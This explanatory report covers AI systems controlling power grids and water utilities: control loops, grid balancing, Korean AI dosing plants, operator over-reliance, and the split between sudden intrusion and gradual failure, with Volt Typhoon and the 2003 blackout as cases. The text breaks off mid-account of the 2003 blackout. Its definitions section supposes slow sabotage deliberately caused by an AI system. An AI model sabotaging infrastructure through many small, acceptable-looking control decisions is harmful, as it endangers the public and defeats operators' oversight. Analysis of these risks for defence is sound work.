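# Sudden Intrusion and Gradual Failure in AI-Controlled Power Grids and Water Utilities

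## How power grids and water systems are controlled

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers, and a water utility treats water and pumps it to taps. Both run largely on automatic control. Small computers start pumps, open valves and switch circuit breakers around the clock, while a few people in a control room watch and step in when something looks wrong. AI systems are beginning to forecast demand, recommend actions and, in some places, change the equipment's settings themselves.

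AI-controlled power grids and water systems can fail suddenly or gradually. In a sudden intrusion, someone gains unauthorised access and the effect shows within minutes or hours. In a gradual failure, harm builds up over many control decisions that each look acceptable, whether or not a saboteur is involved. Judging either risk takes some knowledge of what a control decision is, which machine or person makes it, and how fast the physical system responds.

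### From the sensor to the control room

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller uses that value and a target, called the set-point, to calculate a command. An actuator, such as a valve, motor or breaker, carries out the command, which changes the property the sensor measures.

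A controller might be set to keep the water in a tank at four metres. When the sensor reads 3.7 metres, the controller starts a pump, and when the reading reaches four metres, it stops the pump. The controller has no other information about the water level. If the sensor reads 30 centimetres too high, the controller will keep the water 30 centimetres too low while the operator's screen shows four metres.

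NIST calls a system with this kind of feedback a closed loop. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings, and in manual mode, people do everything. In discussions of AI, "closed-loop control" means more narrowly that the AI's output controls the equipment without a person approving each action. The alternative is advisory mode, where the AI recommends an action and a person carries it out.

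A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, often runs the pumps, valves or breakers in a pumping station or substation. Operators see and command many sites from one control centre through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which supervises the PLCs. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls its field devices at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set-points as required. The PLC handles faster control between polls. Control loops can also be nested, so that one loop's output becomes another's set-point, and their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

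The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University first developed for factories. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies use it in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The table follows their levels and adds examples from power grids and water systems.

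| Level | What sits there | On a grid | In a water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Voltage sensor, breaker | Level sensor, pump, chlorine dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Generator or substation controller | PLC in a pumping station |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or area, including SCADA and operator screens | Operators' view of substations | Operators' view of pumps and tanks |
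| 3 | Site-wide supervision and stored operating data | Archive of past measurements | Archive of flows, levels and doses |
| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Billing, maintenance planning | Billing, purchasing |

Real installations don't separate the levels this clearly, and a grid control centre that covers half a country fits the factory scheme only loosely. The scheme is still useful, mainly because commands flow downwards, so a wrong set-point from level 2 or 3 reaches the pump as an ordinary instruction. CISA's guidance places predictive machine-learning models mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5.

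### Keeping a grid in balance

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand from second to second. How closely they match is measured by frequency, the rate at which the current alternates. The standard frequency is 60 cycles per second (hertz, Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, treats each interconnected grid as one large machine whose generators all turn in step. The machine slows when generation falls below demand and speeds up when generation exceeds it.

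When a large power station drops out, the grid's frequency falls. For about the first 12 seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall by releasing some of its energy. Governors, which work much like cruise control in a car, start to raise each generator's output within seconds. With a typical setting, a generator would go to full output if the frequency fell by 3 Hz, so a fall of 0.3 Hz calls for about a tenth of its capacity. This response stops the fall but leaves the frequency low. Over the next one to ten minutes, control-centre software brings the frequency back to normal by sending new instructions to selected generators. Operators then arrange new reserves over the following hours.

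The software in the control centre steers by a number called area control error (ACE), which shows how far one operator's area is from meeting its obligations. Leaving out small corrections, NERC gives it as:

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Here B is the area's agreed share of frequency support, in megawatts (MW) per 0.1 Hz, and is negative by convention. In NERC's example, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 MW, but 310 MW is flowing in and the frequency is 60.01 Hz. The first bracket gives −10 MW and the frequency term adds 5 MW, so ACE is −5 MW and the area should generate 5 MW more.

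Area control error (ACE) is calculated from meter readings, so a power-line meter that reads slightly wrong can shift the generation of a whole area while the ACE looks normal. NERC therefore expects operators to compare their live readings with separate, more accurate hourly meters. It describes a similar check on frequency. A grid that runs at 60.002 Hz looks normal at any given moment, but a clock driven by it gains 1.2 seconds in ten hours, and comparing that clock with official time reveals the error.

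Frequency is the same across the whole grid, but voltage, the electrical pressure that drives the current, differs from place to place and has to be controlled separately. Operators control it mainly through reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment in every cycle without doing lasting work. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long, lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, so their voltage tends to rise. Operators then connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or have generators absorb more of it.

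### Relays and the single-failure rule

Some faults happen too fast for a control centre to respond. A tree that touches a high-voltage line can draw enough current to wreck equipment in well under a second. Protection relays measure current, voltage or frequency locally and open a breaker when the value crosses a preset limit, without waiting for instructions. Other relays cut off blocks of customers when frequency falls too far, to keep the rest of the grid running.

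Relays protect equipment first, and disconnecting a generator to protect it can harm the grid. The blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a clear recent example. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission system operators, voltage in Spain rose until generators began to disconnect. Those generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and set off more disconnections. The margin between the permitted voltage and the voltage at which generators tripped was small, and many protection settings either departed from the requirements or were inappropriate for the system. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that frequency then fell to 48 Hz and automatic load shedding started. Shedding customers helps when generation is short, but it did not suit this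 fault because it also lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage further.

Grid operators try to avoid such chains by planning for the next loss before it happens. Under the N-1 rule, if any one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, goes out of service, the rest must keep operating within safe limits. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) makes this rule legally binding in Europe. A glossary entry, *(N-1) Criterion*, adds that an operator who no longer meets the rule after a loss must act to restore compliance as soon as reasonably practicable.

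If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW, each now carries 600 MW, and there is no other route, neither line is overloaded and no alarm sounds. Yet the grid already breaks the rule that it must withstand the loss of any one element, because if one line failed, the other would have to carry 1,200 MW. No meter measures the safety margin, which is the distance between the present state and the point at which service or equipment fails. Software has to calculate it by removing each element in turn from a model of the grid and working out where the power would go. The rule does not cover several separate losses in quick succession, as happened in Spain when three large groups of generators, about 2,000 MW in all, dropped out within 20 seconds.

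A control centre receives many measurements, taken at slightly different moments, and some are wrong or missing. State estimation software uses them to calculate the most likely condition of the whole grid. It finds the set of voltages that best fits all the measurements, given the known layout of the network. Because there are more measurements than strictly necessary, the software can check them against one another. If 100 MW enters a substation and the meters on the two lines out read 75 and 40 MW, at least one meter is wrong. The difference between a measurement and the value the model predicts for it is called the residual, and a large residual indicates that the meter may be wrong. This check misses wrong readings that agree with one another, because they do not produce large residuals.

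### Pumps, tanks and chlorine

Water utilities use the same kinds of equipment as power grids, but their control loops keep tank levels, pressure and water chemistry steady. NIST lists water distribution as a typical use of SCADA, and water treatment as a typical use of distributed control systems, which are similar to SCADA but control plants on a single site.

In a common layout, pumps lift treated water into a tank on a hill or a tower, and gravity carries it to customers. The height of the water sets the pressure, roughly one bar for every ten metres, so a tank 40 metres above a tap gives about four bar when little water is moving. A programmable logic controller (PLC) starts the pumps when the water drops to a set level and stops them when it reaches a higher one. Many utilities fill their tanks at night, when electricity is cheap, and let the level fall during the day. Pressure has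 to stay within a band because high pressure can burst pipes and low pressure can let dirty groundwater seep in through leaks.

Chlorine is harder to control than a tank level. The plant adds it in proportion to the flow and corrects the dose using readings from an online analyser a little way downstream. Enough chlorine has to remain to keep bacteria down as far as the last tap, but it reacts with pipe walls and with organic matter in the water, so its concentration falls as the water ages. Water may take days to reach the far end of a network. A change in dose takes just as long to show up there, so the utility cannot rely on readings from the far end alone to set the dose.

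Water utilities also check water quality with samples that staff draw by hand at the plant and at taps around the network. Staff measure the chlorine with a separate instrument and send bottles to a laboratory for bacterial tests, which commonly need about a day of incubation. The samples are few, and each shows the water's condition only at the moment it was taken. But they do not pass through the online sensors or SCADA, so they can reveal an analyser that has drifted out of calibration or a false value on the operator's screen.

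### How long people have to act

NERC explains frequency to newcomers by comparing a grid to a water utility, in which frequency is the water level in the tank, generators are the pumps, and reserves are the standby pumps. The comparison works well except that a grid stores far less relative to demand. A generator's spinning mass holds enough energy to replace its full output for only seconds, while a town that draws 500 cubic metres an hour from a tank holding 6,000 has twelve hours of water left after every pump stops.

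On the grid, then, people prepare the system beforehand and machines handle the emergency. In the Iberian blackout, the first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and the alternating-current links to France and Morocco were lost 24 seconds later. According to Power Magazine, the last remaining link, a direct-current line to France, was lost three seconds after that. Spanish operators switch their shunt reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E found that only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32; the rest could not come on in time. Manual switching had helped during the slower phase of the trouble, which began at 10:30, when voltage started to vary noticeably.

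During an emergency, water operators can often drive to a pumping station, switch it to manual, read a gauge and test the water at a tap. Grid operators must take the equivalent steps in advance. NIST recommends that operational technology in general allow operators to fall back from full automation to partial automation to none. Falling back requires staff who still know how to run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode those skills.

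Water systems can also fail quickly. A pump that stops abruptly can send a damaging pressure wave down a main within seconds, and a district without a tank loses pressure as soon as its pumps stop. A bad chemical dose may reach the nearest customers within an hour. A tank can keep supplying water for hours, but that time helps only once someone notices the problem. If the level sensor is wrong, much of that time may pass before anyone looks. Bacterial test results may also arrive after people have drunk the contaminated water.

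### Safety and security

"Safety" and "security" have separate meanings in this field. CISA's guidance uses "safety" for protecting people and property from physical harm by the equipment, and "security" for protecting information and systems, which means keeping data confidential, unaltered and available. "Safety" here is narrower than in "AI safety", which usually covers harmful behaviour by AI systems of any kind.

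A chlorine analyser that drifts out of calibration is a safety problem because it can make people ill without any intrusion, while the theft of customer records from a utility's billing system is purely a security problem. An intruder who changes the chlorine set-point causes both kinds of problem. Some plants, mostly in the chemical, refining and nuclear industries, have a separate safety instrumented system, whose sensors, logic and actuators bring the process to a safe state when a value crosses a fixed limit. Traditionally this system shares nothing with the ordinary controls, so a fault in one leaves the other working, though some newer designs connect the two.

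Safety and security can conflict. Locking a login after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could keep an operator from preventing a tank overflow. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable. Software updates raise the same problem, because a faulty one can stop a physical process. Operators test updates first and often wait days or weeks for a planned outage to install them, which leaves known weaknesses unfixed in the meantime.

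## What AI decides in grids and water plants today

How much harm a wrong AI output can do depends on whether an operator can correct it before it takes effect. An operator may catch a bad demand forecast on a screen, while a bad chlorine set-point can reach the dosing pump within seconds. People call both kinds of system "AI-controlled", along with a good deal of ordinary automation.

### A ladder of authority

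A plant that adds chlorine to drinking water could use AI at any of four levels of control. At the lowest level, forecasting, the AI might predict that demand will rise by a tenth tomorrow morning, and staff or other software decide how to respond. In advisory mode, the AI might recommend 1.2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and an operator decides whether to enter that value. At the next level, the AI sets the dose itself, but ordinary software rejects any value outside limits that engineers have fixed, perhaps 0.8 to 1.5 milligrams per litre. At the highest level, full closed-loop control, the AI runs the dosing pump over its whole range.

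Choosing a dose within fixed limits is technically also closed-loop control, since nobody approves each change. It belongs on a separate rung because the limits cap the error in any single decision.

The ladder measures a system's independence, not its importance. If a forecast for a region that needs 20,000 MW is 3% too low, operators will schedule 600 MW too little generation, about the output of a large generating unit. A closed-loop controller on one pump acts more independently but might affect only a few streets.

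Most automatic control in power grids and water utilities uses no learned model. The software that corrects area control error and the PLC that keeps a tank filled follow rules that engineers wrote. Conventional optimisation software works out the cheapest pump schedule from equations and prices that people supply. A learned model derives its rule from past data, or from trial and error in a simulator, and may fail when conditions differ from those it was trained on.

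Official definitions of AI can include conventional rule-based control. Guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, counts ladder logic, the rule-based programs in many PLCs, as a form of AI without machine learning. By that definition, almost every utility already has closed-loop AI. It is harder to determine how much authority utilities have given to learned models.

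### Forecasts and planning studies on the grid

Learned models on power grids mostly predict and analyse. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators in the United States and elsewhere already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict changes in supply and demand. "Isolating faults" can mean either telling a repair crew where a line has failed or automatically opening switches around the failure, and these belong at opposite ends of the ladder. Forecasting is easier to place on it. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a partnership between Google and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility in South Carolina, as part of a shift toward AI-driven forecasting.

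Much of the recent American work concerns planning. Before a new power station or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate whether the lines can carry the extra power. Duke Energy now uses AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for parts of these studies, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* (2026). The agents prepare data and run the simulation software that Duke's engineers already used. AWS says the agents cut data preparation from about two weeks of manual work to hours. The engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for the same kind of study. MeriTalk (2026) reports that an Argonne National Laboratory official told a conference that a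 new grid model had run calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, though only in demonstration projects.

None of these tools opens a breaker, but a flawed study could still cause gradual harm if it led a utility to approve a connection that used up the grid's safety margin years later.

Some projects bring AI closer to the control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and AWS are testing AI aids for grid operators in the laboratory's own operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* (2026). A PNNL researcher says the aim is to support human oversight without giving operators too much information. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy also announced grid awards, including one to the Electric Power Research Institute for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks, according to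 POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. The award funds research, so it is little evidence of what utilities run today.

### Learned grid control in simulation

Researchers have given AI more control in simulators. The best-known attempt at learned voltage control is Grid Mind, which Diao, Wang and colleagues presented in *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) as a step towards autonomous grid operation. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. Grid Mind read the voltage at each point of a simulated network and chose voltage set-points for the generators. Its developers tested it in tens of thousands of scenarios on a standard 14-bus network, a small model with 14 connection points, and reported promising performance.

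The test was easier than that number of scenarios suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) reexamined the experiment. The standard network has five machines that control voltage, each with five possible settings, so the program had 3,125 combinations to choose from. The network never had low voltage, even with every load at 120% of normal. Its main fault was that three generators started above the maximum acceptable voltage. The program ended up with two sets of set-points that each worked in every scenario, so an engineer could have used either one as a fixed rule. The experiment showed that reinforcement learning could find a workable setting, but not that a learned controller could manage a large grid whose best settings change from hour to hour.

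The French transmission operator RTE has supported a harder test, a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. The task is topology control, which means changing how lines connect inside substations to reroute power. An operator can relieve an overloaded line this way without paying any power station to change its output. The task is difficult because there are so many possible arrangements. Busbars are the metal bars that join a substation's circuits. In a substation with two busbars and six lines, each line can go on either bar. Swapping the two bars changes nothing, so there are 2⁵, or 32, distinct arrangements. Ten such substations have 32¹⁰ combinations, roughly a million billion.

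*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) reports that entrants used reinforcement learning and hybrid methods. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that learned controllers can work well on these benchmarks, but adds that in real use human operators would have to be able to audit the controllers' recommendations. The word "recommendations" implies that the controllers would advise operators, although in the simulator they act alone.

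Closed-loop AI also affects the grid from the customer's side. RAND's researchers studied AI that adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, which is starting to be used. In their model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the AI more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Grid operators don't supervise the AI in these buildings, but its combined effect reaches the control room as a change in demand.

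### Closed-loop control in Korean water plants

The evidence that learned models run equipment is much firmer in South Korea. K-water, the state-owned water company, started a pilot at its Hwaseong treatment plant in 2020 and had converted 43 plants by 2025, according to Asia Today's *[통합물관리, 미래를 연다②] 사람 경험 대신 축적 데이터…‘AI 정수장’ 물관리 판 바꾼다*, published in May 2026.

The clearest technical account is a K-water presentation, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025). Among other tasks, the AI doses coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together and sink. Previously, an operator tested the water in a laboratory, compared the result with a reference table and adjusted the dose by hand. Responding to a sudden change took more than 30 minutes. The AI reads the water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity in real time and sorts the water into one of ten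 types. It then predicts the right dose, using separate models for conditions such as heavy rain or an algal bloom. The dosing equipment follows the prediction, and later measurements correct it.

The models are fairly simple by the standards of current AI. Several of them combine many small decision trees, and K-water trains them on one to three years of a plant's data. They run every one to five minutes. They control eight treatment processes by setting valve openings, stirring speeds, chlorine and ozone doses, and the schedules for filters and sludge collectors.

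K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, a page on the company's website, describes AI that creates control values and switches pumps on and off. The page also describes an energy management system that "suggests optimal operation plans", so a single plant can use AI both to control equipment and to recommend how to run it.

The Hwaseong plant has 25 employees and runs in four-person teams, but accounts of their role differ. A summary by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describes human involvement in the AI-calculated doses as minimal. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a promotional page from an infrastructure certification scheme, claims that the system eliminates reliance on manual intervention during crises. Shin's slides describe "full autonomous" operation, but Asia Today places K-water's plants at Level 1, or initial autonomy, on the company's own three-level scale.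 It reports both a plan for full autonomy by 2030 and an aim of reaching only Level 2 by then.

K-water's total savings look solid, but the details are less certain. Asia Today reports savings of about 9.4 billion won in 2024 and 11 billion in 2025, against 48.1 billion spent on the 43 plants. Shin breaks down an annual saving of about $6.8 million. The largest share, $3.15 million, comes from monitoring machinery for signs of failure, which makes inspections cheaper. The AI's control of chemical doses accounts for less than a third, with $1.94 million saved on chemicals and disinfection. The figures for Hwaseong differ by source. K-water claims cuts of more than 4% in chemical costs and more than 5% in electricity costs, while Blue Dot Network reports 14% less chemical use and 10% less power. All these numbers come from K-water or from organisations that publicise or certify its work.

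Other Korean utilities have begun to follow. Daejeon's waterworks announced full operation of AI-based automatic coagulant dosing at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. A system that the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology announced in December 2025 was at the demonstration stage, according to the same newspaper's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. K-water has also sold its technology abroad for the first time, to a plant in Ho Chi Minh City that treats 200,000 cubic metres a day. The Korea Herald's *K-water brings AI water management tech to Vietnam* reported in April 2026 that the company would install the technology, which includes automatic chemical dosing, in phases.

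AI may save more energy in sewage treatment, where blowers push air into the tanks to keep useful bacteria alive. The Asia Business Daily's *Stable Water Quality Management and Energy Savings* reports that the city of Guri, by its own figures, cut chemical use by 14% and blower air by 28% in a trial of a "smart" system. A wider government programme did less well. Korea spent more than 60 billion won on pilots of smart sewage plants without setting a performance standard, and 5 of the 17 sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project, according to ministry data reported by 김 (2026), in *[단독] 600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써*. These results show that a few successful sites are a poor guide to the rest, but they don't isolate the effect of AI, because "smart" can cover sensors and conventional automation as well as learned control.

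### Where language models fit

The models that dose chemicals at K-water's plants are not language models. Duke's planning agents fit the pattern described in CISA's guidance, in which language models run on business networks and sometimes use data exported from the OT network.

The waterworks in Busan, South Korea's second city, has an advisory platform made up of several specialised AIs, described in 서울신문's *스스로 판단하고 운영까지… 부산 상수도 ‘AI 스마트 혁신’* (2026). When one AI detects a sign of a leak or contamination, another proposes a response, a third checks the legal requirements, and the platform informs the staff. The city also plans a treatment plant at Myeongjang that will adjust its own chemical doses, due for completion by 2029.

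In an interview with 신 (2026), in *정수장에 축적된 AI 데이터 기술 활용… 상수도 행정 공진화 실증*, the head of the waterworks, Kim Byeong-gi, described an ambition for agents that go beyond answering questions to run digital systems and directly control the physical world. He described no equipment that such an agent already controls. According to their operators and reporters, neither Busan's platform nor the American projects give a language-model agent permission to write commands to OT.

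That could change through ordinary purchasing. CISA and its partners report that some modern PLCs already run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies or balancing loads. They expect vendors to sell more devices with AI that can alter how equipment is controlled. A utility that replaces an old controller might then acquire AI with some control authority without starting an AI project.

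### When advice becomes control

How much control a person keeps in advisory mode depends on whether they have the time, information and confidence to reject the advice.

Suppose a model recommends a chemical dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and one recommendation in 500 is seriously wrong. That makes about four bad recommendations a week. An operator who carefully checks one in ten will find a bad one roughly every two and a half weeks, after some 500 checks. Because the other 499 checks find nothing seriously wrong, even an operator who starts out careful will come to see checking as a waste of time and tends to start accepting the advice at a glance, which leaves the AI choosing the dose.

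More frequent decisions make this worse. If all eight of K-water's processes needed approval every five minutes, operators would face 2,304 approvals a day, or one every 38 seconds. At one-minute intervals, it would be one every 7.5 seconds. At that rate, operators would click "accept" mostly out of habit. Closed-loop control with firm limits can therefore be safer than advisory mode with nominal approval, partly because the limits still work when nobody is paying attention.

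Staffing changes can also leave operators without a basis for disagreeing with the AI. Busan's experienced staff are retiring, and Kim lists as a benefit of AI that anyone could make the same decision without skilled workers. That appeals to a utility with too few people, but a newcomer who has never set a dose without the AI has little to compare its advice with, and may lose or never acquire the skill to run the plant by hand. If laboratory tests and reference tables also fall out of daily use, even an experienced operator loses an independent way to check the AI's advice.

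Operators should accept nearly all of a good model's advice, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that they have stopped thinking. A better measure is how often they reject wrong advice. Utilities could test this in a training simulator by inserting bad recommendations, or by asking operators to choose a dose before they see the model's answer. Regulators have begun to take an interest in dependence on AI. Utility Dive lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that cites risk in "growing dependency".

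### How common closed-loop AI control is

The table places the main examples on the ladder. The Grid Mind and competition entries describe what the program did in a simulator.

| System | What the AI decides | Person's part | Rung | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santee Cooper and Google | Forecasts | Not stated | Forecasting | Partnership announced |
| Duke Energy's agents | How to prepare and run planning studies | Engineers direct the work and decide | Outside live operation | In use |
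| PNNL and AWS | Analysis for grid operators | Operators decide | Advisory | Laboratory tests |
| Busan's platform | Suggested responses to incidents | Staff respond | Advisory | In use |
| Grid Mind | Generator voltage set-points | None in the test | Set-points from a fixed list | Simulation, 2019 |
| RTE's competitions | Connections inside substations | None in the test | Closed-loop | Simulation |
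| K-water's 43 plants | Doses, valves, equipment schedules | Staff on site, little part in dosing | Closed-loop, limits not stated | In operation |
| Daejeon's Wolpyeong plant | Coagulant dose | Not stated | Closed-loop | In full operation from May 2025 |
| Busan's Myeongjang plant | Doses and process settings | Not stated | Closed-loop | Due by 2029 |

Learned models therefore routinely run closed-loop control at dozens of Korean drinking water plants. According to Asia Today, the Korean government is also considering AI for more than 400 local plants. The grid examples are less advanced. There, learned models forecast, speed up studies and advise, while conventional software still makes the fast automatic corrections. These examples are not enough to estimate what percentage of utilities worldwide use AI control, because Korea's water sector is unusually keen on the technology and utilities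 have good reasons not to publish the details of their control systems.

The share of operators that use AI can affect how well a grid performs, even if each system works well on its own. RAND's researchers ran thousands of grid simulations and found that overall performance began to decline as more operators gained AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to them. These are only simulations, but they suggest that the period when only some operators have AI could bring problems that a trial at one utility would miss.

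Even for K-water, neither Shin's slides nor the company's website gives the facts an outsider would most need to judge the risk: the hours each plant spends under AI control, how often staff override it, and the hard limits on each dose. Without those limits, nobody outside the company can tell whether a wrong prediction would waste a little coagulant or send unsafe water to customers.

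## What separates gradual failure from sudden intrusion

A wrong chlorine dose can come from an intruder, a worn sensor or a model that no longer fits the plant, and it can cause harm within an hour or over a year. "Sudden intrusion" and "gradual failure" are two common combinations of cause and speed, but there are several others.

A sudden intrusion is unauthorised access whose effects appear within minutes or hours of the intruder's first harmful command, even if the intruder got in years earlier. Security specialists call the period between entry and either discovery or the first effect "dwell time".

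Gradual failure is harm or loss of safety margin that builds up through control decisions that each look acceptable. It is called slow sabotage if a person or an AI system causes it on purpose, and drift otherwise. Drift happens when sensors, equipment or demand change but the model stays the same.

These definitions combine five separate questions: how fast the harm starts, whether operators can see it, whether anyone intends it, whether it involves unauthorised access, and whether the utility can undo it. Speed and visibility often go together, but a tank can drain quickly while operators see a false reading, and a leak can worsen for years while the utility's own reports record it. Intended harm does not always involve unauthorised access, nor is harm from unauthorised access always intended: an employee with a valid login can sabotage a plant, and a thief who only wants data can accidentally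 crash an old controller.

Under either definition, the damage may or may not be reversible. Operators can often reclose a breaker within minutes, while a burnt-out transformer may take many months to replace. Recalibrating a chlorine analyser is quick, but it does not help people already ill from poorly disinfected water.

The table uses only intent and tempo, with one example in each cell.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
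|---|---|---|
| Someone intends it | The attacks on water utilities in July 2026 | Stuxnet, malware that wore out centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant |
| Nobody intends it | Lightning strikes a power line and a relay disconnects it | A chlorine analyser drifts and the controller doses too little |

Gradual failure fills the right-hand column. Sudden intrusion covers only part of the top-left cell, which also includes sabotage by staff with valid logins. The lightning strike is neither gradual failure nor sudden intrusion. In the right-hand column, the first symptom can be the same in both rows. For example, a low chlorine reading from a hand-drawn sample shows that something is wrong with the dose, but not whether someone caused the problem deliberately.

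### A toy model of a shrinking margin

A toy model shows how a system can become much more dangerous while nothing visible happens. Suppose a grid faces one disturbance a week, such as the loss of a generator, and fails if the disturbance is larger than its safety margin. Disturbances average 200 MW and follow an exponential distribution, so small ones are common and large ones rare. The chance of failure in any week is then:

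P(failure) = e^(−margin ÷ 200)

| Margin | Chance of failure in a week | Chance of at least one failure in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 0.7% | 30% |
| 800 MW | 1.8% | 62% |
| 600 MW | 5.0% | 93% |

These numbers are illustrative and meant to show how the risk grows. Real grids fail far less often. Every 139 MW of margin lost doubles the weekly risk of failure, so losing 40% of the margin makes failure about seven times as likely.

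If the margin shrinks from 1,000 to 600 MW by 10 MW a week for 40 weeks, no single step stands out against disturbances that average 200 MW. The grid has a 41% chance of getting through all 40 weeks without failing, compared with 76% if the margin had stayed at 1,000 MW. Forty weeks without a failure are therefore less than twice as likely with a constant margin as with a shrinking one, so they are only weak evidence that the margin is intact.

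In the model, an intrusion is an extra disturbance. If someone disconnects 700 MW in an otherwise calm week, the grid with the full margin survives, but the grid with the eroded margin fails. The intrusion and the erosion cause that failure together, so an investigation of the intruder alone would miss part of the cause.

The model is simplified, since a real margin cannot be reduced to one number and is not independent of disturbances. A heatwave, for example, can raise demand and disable equipment in the same week. If very large disturbances are more common than an exponential distribution predicts, even the full margin is less safe than the table indicates, and the same erosion may multiply the risk by less than seven.

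### Volt Typhoon: years of access, no physical effect yet

US agencies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state, which denies any involvement. In February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory from CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and other partners, described the group's break-ins at energy, water, transport and communications organisations. The intruders were mostly in office networks, and in some cases had kept their access for at least five years. In one confirmed case they had reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second.

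Once inside, the group did little except study the network and renew its access. Its choice of targets and its behaviour did not match ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt OT. The following month, CISA (2024) said the purpose was disruptive or destructive activity "in the event of a major crisis or conflict" with the United States. The agencies inferred this intent from the group's behaviour, since none of these accounts describes it shutting down a pump or a breaker.

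Volt Typhoon has stayed active. In February 2026, The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* quoted Rob Lee, chief executive of the industrial security firm Dragos, saying there are compromised sites "we will never find". Lee thinks several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the intruders, but many water utilities never will. Dragos sells this kind of expertise, so it has a financial interest in the warning.

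Later evidence is consistent with this. In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, described a relay network that Volt Typhoon had used for about three years. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026) reports that the intruders erased or altered logs in several cases. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) summarises other outlets' reports that Lumen had notified hundreds of victims, including some in water and energy, and that multiple utilities had dealt with related problems over the past year. The claim about utilities rests on anonymous sources, and Lumen's lead researcher warned against treating the findings as a complete census. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese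 hackers*, reports that officials still say such adversaries could shut off power.

Volt Typhoon is best described as preparation for a sudden intrusion, with a dwell time of years. It doesn't yet meet the definition of a sudden intrusion, because it has had no visible effect, or of gradual failure, because nobody has reported a run of altered control decisions. In the toy model, it leaves the margin at 1,000 MW but adds a large disturbance that someone can time and that could strike several utilities in the same week.

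That classification affects where a utility should look. Comparing sensors would not expose intruders who have left every reading correct, so staff would have to examine logins and network records, including the logs that the group tends to erase. Dragos found that during 2025 the group began interacting directly with devices connected to OT networks and stealing sensor and operating data. If the group used that access to shift set-points a little at a time, the classification would change to slow sabotage.

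### The 2003 blackout: hours of silence, then minutes of collapse

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand. Parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the blackout's origin to Ohio, and mainly to the utility FirstEnergy.

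FirstEnergy lost its Eastlake 5 generating unit at 13:31. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software in its control room froze. The main alarm server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room realised that the alarm system was not working properly. The company's IT staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms stayed frozen.

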